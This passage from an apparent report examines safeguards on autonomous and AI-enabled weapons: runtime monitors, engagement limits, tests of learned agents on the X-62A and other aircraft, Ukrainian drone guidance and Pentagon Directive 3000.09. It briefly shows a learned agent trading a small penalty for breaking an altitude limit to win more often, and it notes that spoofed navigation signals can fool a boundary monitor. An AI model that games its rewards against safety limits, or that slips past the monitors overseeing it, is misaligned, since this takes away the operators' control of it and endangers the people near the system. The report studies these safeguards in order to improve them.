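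The designers had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system therefore won't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. Ranking collision prevention last makes sense given how pilots respond to false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

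In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out which automatic recoveries pilots would consider needless. The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery can prevent a crash. If the system takes over with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot should already have acted, so the designers don't count the intervention as a nuisance.

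Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the final development programme included 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 560. They probably weren't, since each flight averaged about 16 recoveries. Counting each flight as one trial raises the limit to about 1 in 34.

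Service since late 2014 provides better evidence that the system works in real emergencies. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, figures the head of its Israeli branch repeats in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes another save in an F-22. The US Navy is about to fit the system to two of its jet types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

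The number of saves doesn't show how often Auto GCAS took over needlessly, or how many jets hit the ground despite it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which also helped develop the system, claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The saves make a large benefit very plausible, but they can't establish a figure as precise as 98%.

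### Why identity is harder to monitor than height

Auto GCAS can measure almost everything it needs, because the jet's instruments provide its position and speed, and the mapped terrain does not move. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because they do move. AFRL later developed a combined system to prevent both kinds of collision and successfully flight-tested it in 2017. But the aircraft had to send each other their position, speed and altitude, and the laboratory reported that it still lacked a suitable encrypted data link for regular service.

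An air-defence battery can't directly measure whether an aircraft is friendly. It has to infer this from a transponder reply, a flight path or an image, any of which can mislead. A monitor designed to block every launch at a friendly aircraft won't correct a mistaken identification if it gets its information from the battery's target recogniser. It will block launches at jets that the recogniser has labelled friendly, which the battery wouldn't have attacked anyway, but approve every launch at a jet that the recogniser has mistaken for a missile. A formal proof that the monitor always obeys its rule wouldn't help, because the error occurs before the monitor applies the rule.

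A monitor with its own source of information could catch some of these errors, but it would be a second recogniser and would make its own mistakes.

Auto GCAS also has a backup that is nearly always safe, which is to climb. An air-defence battery may have no equivalent. If time runs out before the crew can tell whether a friendly jet or a cruise missile is approaching, holding fire could let a missile reach the airfield, and firing could shoot down a friendly jet. Runtime assurance then has no safe action to switch to.

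Runtime assurance is much more useful for keeping a weapon inside a permitted area than for checking that it has recognised a target correctly. Suppose an attack drone flies at 50 metres per second and needs 200 metres to turn away from a boundary straight ahead. If its controls take a second to respond, the monitor must order the turn at least 250 metres before the boundary. Engineers can test that calculation without defining what a tank looks like. The monitor can still fail if an enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals that give it the wrong position for the drone, so it needs another way to check the position, or a wider margin.

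### Limits on area, time and number of shots

A smaller search area gives a weapon fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a munition wrongly flags 1% of civilian lorries and searches an area containing 200 of them. The chance that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.99^200 = 87%

If the commander cuts the system's area of operation by 90%, leaving 20 lorries, the chance of an unintended engagement falls to 18%. These figures assume that the system assesses each lorry once and that its errors are independent.

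Operators of some homing missiles rely largely on area limits to ensure that the missile hits the right target. The Department of Defense classifies a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. The seeker may be unable to distinguish an enemy ship from a ferry, in which case the operator has to know where the ferry is. The area limit then fails if the ferry changes course and enters the area.

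Time limits help because information about an area goes out of date. If a reconnaissance aircraft finds no civilians on a road at noon, that report is a safer basis for an attack at 12:05 than for one by a munition still searching at 14:00. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the intended time and area, or else stop or get input from an operator. This rule guards against changes that the weapon may not detect. However, a limit that is too tight can make the weapon stop searching before it finds a real target.

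A limit on the number of shots can prevent a long series of mistaken launches, though it doesn't make the first one less likely. A battery might have permission to launch two interceptors automatically, after which an operator must renew that permission. This pause gives the crew a chance to stop the system if its software has mistaken friendly jets for missiles, but it could be disastrous if ten real missiles are approaching. Commanders may need to change such limits as the threat changes, much as they do with weapons control orders, which set how freely crews may fire.

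### Transponders and second sensors

An encrypted transponder reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the right equipment and codes to imitate it. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because friendly transponders can fail. If transponders had failed on 1% of the coalition's sorties in the 2003 Iraq war, about 410 friendly flights would not have replied, compared with nine ballistic missiles aimed at areas that Patriots defended.

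The fault can also be in the battery, as when the Patriot that shot down the Tornado lacked the codes for one identification mode. Engineers can reduce these failures with a cockpit warning that the transponder has failed and a test that confirms a battery has its codes before it can fire automatically. Neither measure protects the many civilians on the ground who carry no transponder.

Requiring two independent sensors to agree before a weapon fires can prevent some mistaken engagements. A radar might mistake a metal shed for a vehicle, but a thermal camera would show that it has no warm engine, so the weapon won't fire. However, an enemy can fool both sensors by putting a heater inside a metal decoy, and thick smoke may leave the weapon with only the radar. The two recognition systems can also share an error even if their sensors work differently, for example because the people who labelled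 the training data made the same mistakes in both sets.

Requiring two sensors to agree on a target also means missing more real ones. If each sensor detects 95% of real targets and their misses are independent, both will detect only about 90%. Troops under attack may be tempted to act on a detection by either sensor alone, in which case the second sensor would add false alarms instead of screening them out.

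### Refusing to judge unfamiliar inputs

The laboratory tests with cloud and noise showed that a recogniser's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input differs from its training data. Developers can add a separate check that compares each input with that data and makes the weapon hold fire if the difference is too great. This can stop an attack on an object the recogniser has no label for, such as a combine harvester.

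Suppose the check refuses 90% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly refuses 5% of familiar ones. On a day when 30% of vehicles look unfamiliar, it will refuse about 31% of all vehicles, and unfamiliar ones will make up about 4% of those it accepts, down from 30%. If snow then makes every vehicle look unfamiliar, the weapon will refuse 90% of them, and all those it still accepts will be unfamiliar. A commander may decide the weapon is useless and order someone to disable the check when it is most needed.

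An enemy can also exploit a weapon's refusal to fire on doubtful targets. If unusual metal cages on a tank make the weapon hold fire, they are a cheap form of protection. On a slow search mission, the weapon can pass doubtful images to a person and keep looking, but in air defence that person may have only seconds to decide.

### Interlocks, lost links and self-destruction

An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a lift that can't move while its doors are open. In a weapon, an interlock can keep the warhead unarmed until the munition has sensed its launch and travelled a safe distance. Another can cut a gun's firing circuit whenever the barrel points towards friendly troops.

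These devices prevent accidents around the launcher and some handling errors, but they can't detect that a target is the wrong one. They can also fail by measuring the wrong thing. In the South African gun accident, an interlock that checked only the direction the computer had commanded might have missed the broken traverse mechanism, while a sensor on the barrel could have detected the movement. Crews can also bypass interlocks, for instance by taping down a switch that slows their work.

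Designers must also decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. The Department of Defense lists degraded communications among the causes of failure but has no separate rule for lost contact. Under its general rule on the time and area of an engagement, a weapon must stop if it can't finish as intended and can't get input from its operator.

Making a weapon break off its attack when it loses its radio link protects people whom the operator would have spared, but it also lets an enemy stop the weapon by jamming the link. Armies facing heavy jamming have a strong reason to let weapons continue alone. A compromise is to let a munition attack a fixed target that the operator selected before the link failed, such as a bunker at known coordinates, but not search for new ones. This works less well against moving targets. An operator-supervised system also loses its supervision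 when the link fails, so its designers need to decide whether it is safe to use without a supervisor.

An abort command can stop a mistaken attack after launch. In the hypothetical engagement, the interceptor takes ten seconds to reach the jet. If someone at the airfield recognises the pilot's voice six seconds after launch and the abort order takes two seconds to reach the interceptor, the crew can still destroy the interceptor two seconds before impact. Two more seconds of delay would make the order useless. The link must also reject forged commands, or the enemy could destroy every interceptor in flight.

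Self-destruction limits the danger from a weapon that has missed its target, lost its link or run out of permitted time. The mechanism can fail, and a 2% failure rate would leave ten live munitions on the ground out of every 500 meant to self-destruct. When it works, fragments fall on whatever is below, so a munition may need to fly to an empty area first, which it may be unable to do if it is out of fuel.

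### How sure a crew should be before firing

Even with these safeguards, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough for a system to act, which depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, whose designers tolerate very few false alarms, with a lift door, which should nearly always reopen if it might be about to hit someone. A needless reopening delays people by a few seconds, and they can usually take the stairs instead.

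The same reasoning gives a threshold for firing. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, C_false the cost of attacking a harmless object and C_miss the cost of letting a hostile one through. Firing is a mistake if the object is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding fire is a mistake if the object is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Firing is better when

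(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If attacking a harmless object is 99 times as bad as missing a hostile one, the threshold for firing is a 99 ÷ (99 + 1), or 99%, probability that the object is hostile. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a hostile object is four times as bad as attacking a harmless one, it is 20%. The formula ignores the price of the interceptor and assumes that the interceptor is as likely to hit a harmless object as a hostile one. It also doesn't determine whether firing at a track that is 80% likely to be harmless would be lawful, or how to weigh pilots' lives against a runway. People have to settle those questions before they decide how much weight to give each mistake.

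The calculation goes badly wrong if the probability is wrong. Suppose firing on a harmless track is 99 times as bad as holding fire on a hostile one, and the console reports a 99% chance that each of 100 tracks is hostile. If that figure is correct, one track on average is harmless. Firing at all of them and holding fire on all of them then have the same expected loss of 99 units, so the commander is at the threshold.

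Now suppose that only 80% are hostile, though the console still displays the number the commander asked for. Firing at all 100 means attacking 20 harmless objects, for a loss of 1,980 units. Holding fire would let 80 hostile objects through, for a loss of 80 units. The rule that seemed to balance the two mistakes now produces almost 25 times as much loss as holding fire.

Smoke or a new sensor could produce such an error, but so could a recogniser that is working perfectly. Suppose half the tracks in its training data were hostile, and it was well calibrated on that mixture. A reported 99% then means odds of 99 to 1 that a track is hostile. If only about 4% of the tracks in the field are hostile, engineers have to multiply those odds by about 0.04, which gives about 4 to 1, or 80%.

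Engineers who know about the different mixture can correct for it, in this case by raising the firing threshold from a reported 99% to about 99.96% to get a real 99%. But they might not know how many hostile tracks to expect, and the recogniser's scores may be inaccurate so close to certainty.

Crews can also wait. Suppose the real probability that the object is hostile is 80% and a call to the airfield would confirm what it is, but the delay carries a 5% chance of missing the chance to fire. With the same loss values as before, the expected loss is 19.8 units for firing at once, 0.8 for holding fire permanently, and 0.04 (0.8 × 0.05) for making the call. The best design improvement may therefore be a radar that detects the object sooner or a faster line to the airfield, since either could give the crew time to call.

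## What field trials and wartime use show

In December 2022 the US Air Force began flying the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, with learned software at the controls. A runtime monitor was there to catch dangerous manoeuvres, and pilots on board could switch the software off. The Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses the jet for experiments with flight controls. Much of the software came from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which was meant to establish whether pilots could trust AI in a dogfight.

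### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The programs that flew the jet, known as agents, learned by trial and error. In simulation, an agent moves the stick, rudder and throttle, earns points for good results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, this took "billions" of simulated runs. An early agent beat an Air Force pilot 5–0 in a simulated contest in 2020, but Defense News (2024) reports that the early agents hadn't yet learned the safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

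Real flights needed those rules. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, lists two in *Autonomy for the World*, which were to stay above 10,000 feet and to keep at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. A Pentagon update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) also lists limits on how hard an agent could fly the jet, combat training rules, and a requirement for a clear line of fire.

Developers can find and correct rule violations in simulation. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for a win, and diving below a 10,000-foot altitude limit raises its chance of winning from 60% to 80%, which is worth 20 points on average. If the penalty for breaking the limit is only 10 points, the agent will learn to dive. Developers who see this in the simulation logs can raise the penalty to 50 points and retrain the agent. It will still dive in the rare situations where diving raises its chance of winning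 by more than 50 percentage points.

This may be one reason Shield AI aimed for "near-zero" violations instead of none. Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that built the software connecting the agents to the jet, also checked the safety and training rules before flights. These checks were tests, and the Pentagon update acknowledged that formal verification methods for such agents did not yet exist.

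The team therefore relied heavily on the X-62A's monitor, which dates from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the monitor's "safety trips" track more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the trips let "completely unproven robots" fly the jet with no more risk than a normal F-16 flight.

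In September 2023 the agents flew against a human pilot in another F-16. They began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A, watched its systems and switched between agents. Defense News reports that they never had to take over the flying. The Air Force's own account (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*) makes the narrower claim that no pilot used the safety switch during the dogfights. Neither account gives the number of automatic safety trips, which would better show how often the agents came close to a limit.

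Both accounts put the total at 21 test flights, although Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average, so the flights weren't trials of one system. If they had been independent trials of one system, 21 flights without a takeover would put the upper limit on the takeover rate at about 1 in 7 flights under the 3/n rule.

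DARPA claims in a video that the jet never broke human norms for safe flight, as reported in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). This is good evidence that engineers can test learned agents safely with a strong monitor and careful preparation, but much weaker evidence that the agents would be safe without them. The school's commandant, James Valpiani, said there was still no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

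The flights also exposed differences between simulation and reality. DARPA (2023) described the early differences as expected and not major. In an example from Shield AI, the company's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and the test pilots suggested limiting its closing speed according to the distance to the other aircraft. Engineers added that limit to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately, though it gives no figures.

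The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours, because the safety trips didn't depend on the agent. A newer monitor, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), passed all 14 of its test points on the same jet in September 2024, but a human pilot supplied the commands.

### Manoeuvres that crews did not expect

In 2025, test-pilot students and Lockheed Martin used the X-62A for Have Remy, a project in which agents tried to evade simulated missiles. Engineers trained the agents in simplified simulations and randomly varied the conditions, hoping that the real aircraft's behaviour would be within the range the agents had practised. Aerospace America reports that at least five agents were then used in about half a dozen live flights.

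Participants agreed that the agents' skills had carried over to the real jet, but the agents sometimes flew in ways that a fighter pilot on the project didn't recognise as missile evasion. Once, an agent turned the jet left by banking right and pushing the nose, which lifted the crew out of their seats. That manoeuvre may have been a good way to escape a missile, so it doesn't count as a failure of the agent, but it would be a problem for a pilot flying close beside the aircraft who had to guess where it would go next. The crew took over whenever an agent evaded the missile, suffered a simulated hit or exceeded a safety limit, but Aerospace America doesn't give a count for each outcome.

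Keeping track of an agent is harder when nobody is on board. In July 2023 the Air Force flew learned agents on the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe the test team's hazard analysis before the flight in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*. In STPA, analysts list every command a person or machine can give. For each command, they ask how it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon, and then look for reasons each might happen.

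In one example, an uncrewed aircraft is low on fuel. Its software measures sideways drift high above the runway, treats this as a sign of too much crosswind, and abandons the landing. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine and expects the aircraft to land, so she doesn't order it to. The aircraft could run out of fuel even though no part has broken.

For the XQ-58A, the analysts assumed that the agent might do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards could cope. They found three gaps:

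- The limiters capped the size of each command, but couldn't block dangerous combinations or a growing back-and-forth oscillation.
- Engineers could not easily change the altitude and speed limits that disabled the agent, so the only way to test this cut-off was to push the aircraft to its real limits.
- The remote pilot had no direct sign of what the agent was doing. The display could show "autonomy mode" when the agent wasn't in control.

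Training the agent better wouldn't have fixed the pilot's display. The team could work around these gaps with test procedures, but Bowers and Thomas found that approach heavy-handed and recommended doing the analysis while engineers are still designing the aircraft.

### Finding which part failed

When a learned system misses its target, even its developers may not know why. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), the first real flights of an uncrewed interceptor went badly. The flight controller might have learned habits that worked only in simulation, or the perception system might have given it poor information about the target. The researchers therefore had the interceptor chase a virtual target, which it didn't need to detect.

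When the test did not depend on perception, the controller flew much as it had in simulation, including a tendency to swing the rudder rapidly from side to side. It also had a fault that had not appeared in simulation. Each training engagement had ended when the interceptor reached the target, so the controller had never learned what to do afterwards. In real flight, the interceptor therefore passed straight through the virtual target and then manoeuvred violently to get it back in view.

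Another problem was the data rate. The controller had trained on 40 to 50 readings a second, but earlier flights had provided only 10 to 20. An observer on the ground could easily have mistaken the effects of late data for those of poor training.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are new uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Their most serious reported mishap occurred on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, injuring nobody. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the aircraft's maker, General Atomics, traced the crash to an autopilot calculation involving weight and centre of gravity. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, a trade magazine article, the company's president, David Alexander, says the fault was in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

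Hand-written software can make such an error, and nothing in the company's explanation points to a learned component. General Atomics changed the software and resumed flights after safety reviews. Alexander said the company was applying the lessons to the rest of its fleet. His explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company selling the aircraft.

Testing has since moved closer to combat. In November 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Shield AI's software had flown several of these aircraft together and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. In December, a YFQ-42 launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). These are achievements in control and engineering, but they don't show whether the software could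 tell an enemy jet from an airliner.

### Collisions between drone boats

The US Navy had a more public failure in July 2025, during a test of autonomous boats off California. Jeans reports for Reuters that one boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The American companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. In a separate test some weeks earlier, an accident threw the captain of a support boat into the water.

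The collision involved at least two failures, since one boat stopped and the other didn't avoid it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed while the other drifted. A software glitch may explain why the first boat stalled, but not why the second didn't go around it. The second boat's sensors might have missed the drifting boat, its navigation software might have responded to it incorrectly, or somebody might have set an unsafe course.

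TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which summarises the Reuters investigation, also mentions communication failures and human error. It calls for better coordination between the software on the boats and the software outside them. The accidents are therefore stronger evidence about integrating different companies' systems in a hurry than about learned recognition.

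Public databases can lose this distinction. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in an international incident monitor whose text is labelled as AI-generated, attributes the accidents to "AI-related malfunctions". Anyone who used such entries to measure how often learned systems fail would be counting accidents whose causes have not been publicly established.

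### Ukraine's drones in their last seconds

The largest body of wartime experience comes from Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot. The link usually fails near the target, when precise steering matters most. Developers responded with software that steers the drone for the last part of its flight. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, reports that such software spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and among longer-range ones in 2026.

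Typically, the pilot flies the drone towards the target by its camera feed, then marks an object on the screen. The software stores the object's appearance, searches each new video frame for the closest match, and steers to keep that match in the centre. In a ministry description carried by Euromaidan Press (2026), the drone also switches from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. Litnarovych, of the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, cites a British report that the switch happens in the last several hundred metres.

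If the software takes over steering with 500 metres left to fly and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, the software steers for 20 seconds. In that time, a lorry moving at 10 metres a second travels 200 metres. If a civilian car pulls alongside the lorry, the pilot can call off the attack only if jamming has not cut the link to the drone.

The pilot may mark the wrong object, in which case perfect tracking leads to an unintended engagement. The software may also lose a correctly marked target, for instance behind a tree, and lock on to something similar nearby. Like a homing missile, a drone that attacks only what its pilot marked counts as semi-autonomous.

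CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine's systems typically don't find, select and attack targets by themselves. Some drones, however, may do more. The ministry describes software that identifies military equipment in live video during the final phase. Janes (2026), a defence intelligence company, describes the Hornet, a munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres, as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. As with Anduril's Altius drone, this capability doesn't show whether a person or the weapon chooses the target in practice.

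Claims about hit rates come from people with very different knowledge and interests:

- In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.
- In March 2025 Breaking Defense, reporting on the CSIS study, put AI-guided drones at three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones.
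- A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones claimed a "success rate above 80%" for the Hornet, as reported in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

The first two claims are consistent only near the bottom of the official's range. If manually flown drones hit 30% of the time, a threefold improvement gives 90%, but if they hit 50% of the time, it gives an impossible 150%. A fourfold improvement is impossible from any rate above 25%. The Russian channel has less reason to exaggerate the success of a Ukrainian weapon, but it has no obvious way to know how many Hornets missed, and it does not define what counts as a success.

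Pilots have given mixed accounts of AI targeting. One, callsign Mex, described a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025). Another, Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly. Both may be right, since software that can track a parked tank may lose a vehicle bouncing over rough ground.

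This guidance very plausibly helps drones hit more often under jamming, because a drone with no link and no guidance has little chance of hitting a moving target. But none of these figures measures how often drones attack the wrong object, and a strike on a civilian van could be recorded as a hit.

### The Kargu-2 claim

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has pursued people concerns fighting in Libya in 2020. In a 2021 report, a United Nations panel of experts described drones and autonomous weapons, "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, pursuing retreating fighters. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

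The report did not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target in any particular attack, or that one killed anybody while doing so, and neither has been proven since. An operator can also direct the drone, so finding one in Libya does not show how it was used.

### Why there is no accident rate

Outsiders cannot calculate a combat accident rate for weapons that use machine learning, because they know neither the number of unintended engagements nor the total number of engagements.

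The closest thing to a count of use is a defence source's statement to Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months, most of them using AI guidance. If there were exactly 10,000 and the Russian channel's 80% hit rate was right, about 2,000 would have failed. If 2% of those failures were strikes on the wrong object, there would have been 40 unintended engagements, or 0.4% of launches. If half of them were, there would have been 1,000, or 10%. A hit rate therefore does very little to narrow down the accident rate, even if all 8,000 successes hit what the crews intended.

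Wreckage seldom shows what caused a mishap. If the remains of a drone are found beside a burnt civilian van, the pilot may have mistaken the van for a military vehicle, the tracker may have switched from a lorry to the van, or the software may have selected the van by itself. The drone may also have been under manual control throughout, or have fallen there after jamming. Surviving parts might reveal whether it carried a guidance computer, but not whether the computer was steering. The explosion may destroy any stored data, and the pilot's video ends when the link is lost, which is when the software is most likely to be acting alone. By contrast, investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had second-by-second recordings from a ship that survived.

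Armed forces and companies also choose what to release. The Air Force withheld the results of the X-62A dogfights on national security grounds, and the public learned of the boat collision because Reuters obtained videos of it. Shield AI and General Atomics have products to sell, and Ukraine is offering its targeting technology to Britain, so all three have reasons to advertise success. Their accounts can still be accurate, but a company that reports a good flight has little reason to say how many poor ones came before it, and an army that published its drones' targeting errors would show the enemy what confuses the drones.

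## Operating procedures, approval rules and audits

During a battle, a commander can change what a weapon's crew may fire at, but not the weapon's software. In US and other NATO air-defence units, commanders do this mainly through three standing instructions called weapons control orders.

### How units limit fire

Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or when a superior formally orders it. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at objects they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly.

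Suppose a battery tracks 100 aircraft, five of them hostile. The crew correctly identifies three of the hostile aircraft and can't identify the other two. Of the 95 friendly aircraft, it correctly identifies 90, can't identify four, and mistakes one for an enemy. If the crew fires at everything the order allows, and nobody has to fire in self-defence, the results are:

| Order | Hostile aircraft engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged |
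|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 |
| Weapons tight | 3 of 5 | 1 of 95 |
| Weapons free | 5 of 5 | 5 of 95 |

"Weapons free" makes sense during a mass attack when all friendly aircraft are on the ground, but it would have been reckless over Iraq in 2003, when many friendly aircraft were flying.

A stricter order might not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in that war. The software had labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, so the crew believed they were firing in self-defence, which even a "weapons hold" order allows.

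Commanders can also set different orders for different kinds of target, such as "hold" for aircraft and "free" for ballistic missiles. The software's label helps determine which order applies. If the software labels a friendly jet as a ballistic missile, as it apparently did with the American F/A-18 in 2003, the crew can shoot the jet down while following their orders exactly.

Identification criteria set out what evidence a crew needs before it calls an object hostile or friendly. Some criteria rely on observations of the object, such as a transponder reply or a pilot's visual report. Others are procedural. An aircraft that flies along an agreed corridor, at the agreed height and time, counts as friendly unless something suggests otherwise. Commanders also reserve some airspace for missiles and keep friendly aircraft out of it. These arrangements work even if the battery's recogniser is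 poor, but they depend on good planning, which was missing in the Tornado case.

Rules of engagement set the wider conditions for using force. They often allow a crew to fire in response to a hostile act, such as an attack, or to signs of hostile intent. Intent is much harder to judge, because the crew has to infer it from things like course, speed and unanswered warnings.

Crews practise these procedures in drills, including how to stop an engagement. In US air defence, "cease fire" means launching no more missiles but letting those in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency command to stop launching and, if possible, destroy missiles already in flight. Neither is the same as "weapons hold". In the invented engagement, an abort order destroys the interceptor two seconds before it reaches a friendly jet. If the crew had heard "cease fire" instead, they would have let the interceptor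 hit the jet.

Public documents give only a partial account of what changed for Patriot crews after 2003. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, but that doesn't show what the Army did. Some of the same ideas appear in the Pentagon's general rules for autonomous weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive sets requirements for how the department develops, tests, approves and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they use AI. It bans no particular weapon, an official told Breaking Defense when the revision came out. In the department's own account of the revision, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official expects AI to play a growing role but not to be part of every autonomous weapon.

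Weapons must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Testing continues after the first full operational trials. If engineers change the software, testers have to check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features and identify any new operating states (conditions or modes the system can be in). For example, if engineers gave the invented missile battery a special mode for small drones, testers would have to examine how the battery behaved in that mode and what triggered it.

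The services must also watch for changes that could cause failures, whether in a weapon's surroundings, its incoming data or the way troops use it. This is close to a rule about distribution shift, although the directive doesn't use the term.

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive stated that these measures "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. Since 2023, they must provide "sufficient confidence" instead. The newer wording is more realistic, since no practical number of tests can rule out rare failures. But the directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It assigns a senior research official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and doesn't specify whether a weapon needs 300 trials without a failure or 30,000.

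The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required a weapon to complete each engagement within the time its commander intended, or else stop or seek further input. The 2023 revision is stricter, adding limits on geographic area and other constraints. The area limit matters for a munition that can search for hours, because it could keep to its time limit and still attack something in the next valley.

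The 2023 revision suggests making displays easier to understand by showing clearly which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. This would have addressed a problem in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, when the operators apparently didn't realise that bringing the battery to "ready" would make it fire. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

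The services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can't do. Commanders must use each weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing and approval. A battery whose recogniser had passed tests only in the desert would therefore need further review before anyone sent it to the Arctic.

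The 2023 revision removed a useful rule that required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure the weapons would not select and attack new targets by themselves if they lost communications. Removing the rule may have little legal effect, since a weapon intended to select its own targets isn't semi-autonomous by definition. But designers no longer have an explicit instruction for handling lost communications, which jamming has made routine in Ukraine.

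### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

Before development, reviewers check that the weapon's design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also check that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they look at test results, training and displays, and check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in an unintended way.

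The exemptions cover a lot of weapons, as these examples show:

| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Battery that launches only at targets an operator has selected | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Battery defending a crewed base that launches automatically at incoming missiles while an operator can stop it | No | Supervised defence against equipment |
| Jammer that automatically disables drones | No | Non-lethal force, without physical impact, against equipment |
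| Supervised gun that automatically fires at people near a base | Yes | The defensive exemption covers equipment only |
| Munition that searches an area and attacks launchers by itself | Yes | Autonomous and outside the exemptions |

The defensive exemption would cover new weapons used in much the same way as the Patriot and Aegis systems in the accidents of 1988, 2003 and 2024. It makes sense because a crew facing many missiles at once may have no time to approve each shot, and an operator can still intervene. But most of the public accident evidence comes from this kind of defence, and an aircraft counts as equipment even though there are people inside. Exempt weapons don't need the agreement of the three senior officials, but they must still meet the directive's testing and design requirements and get approval through ordinary channels.

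In 2023, the Department of Defense added another exemption from senior review, for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The exemption could cover a drone boat that automatically shoots at an approaching drone, as long as an operator can stop it. The argument for quick defense is weaker here because there is no crew to save.

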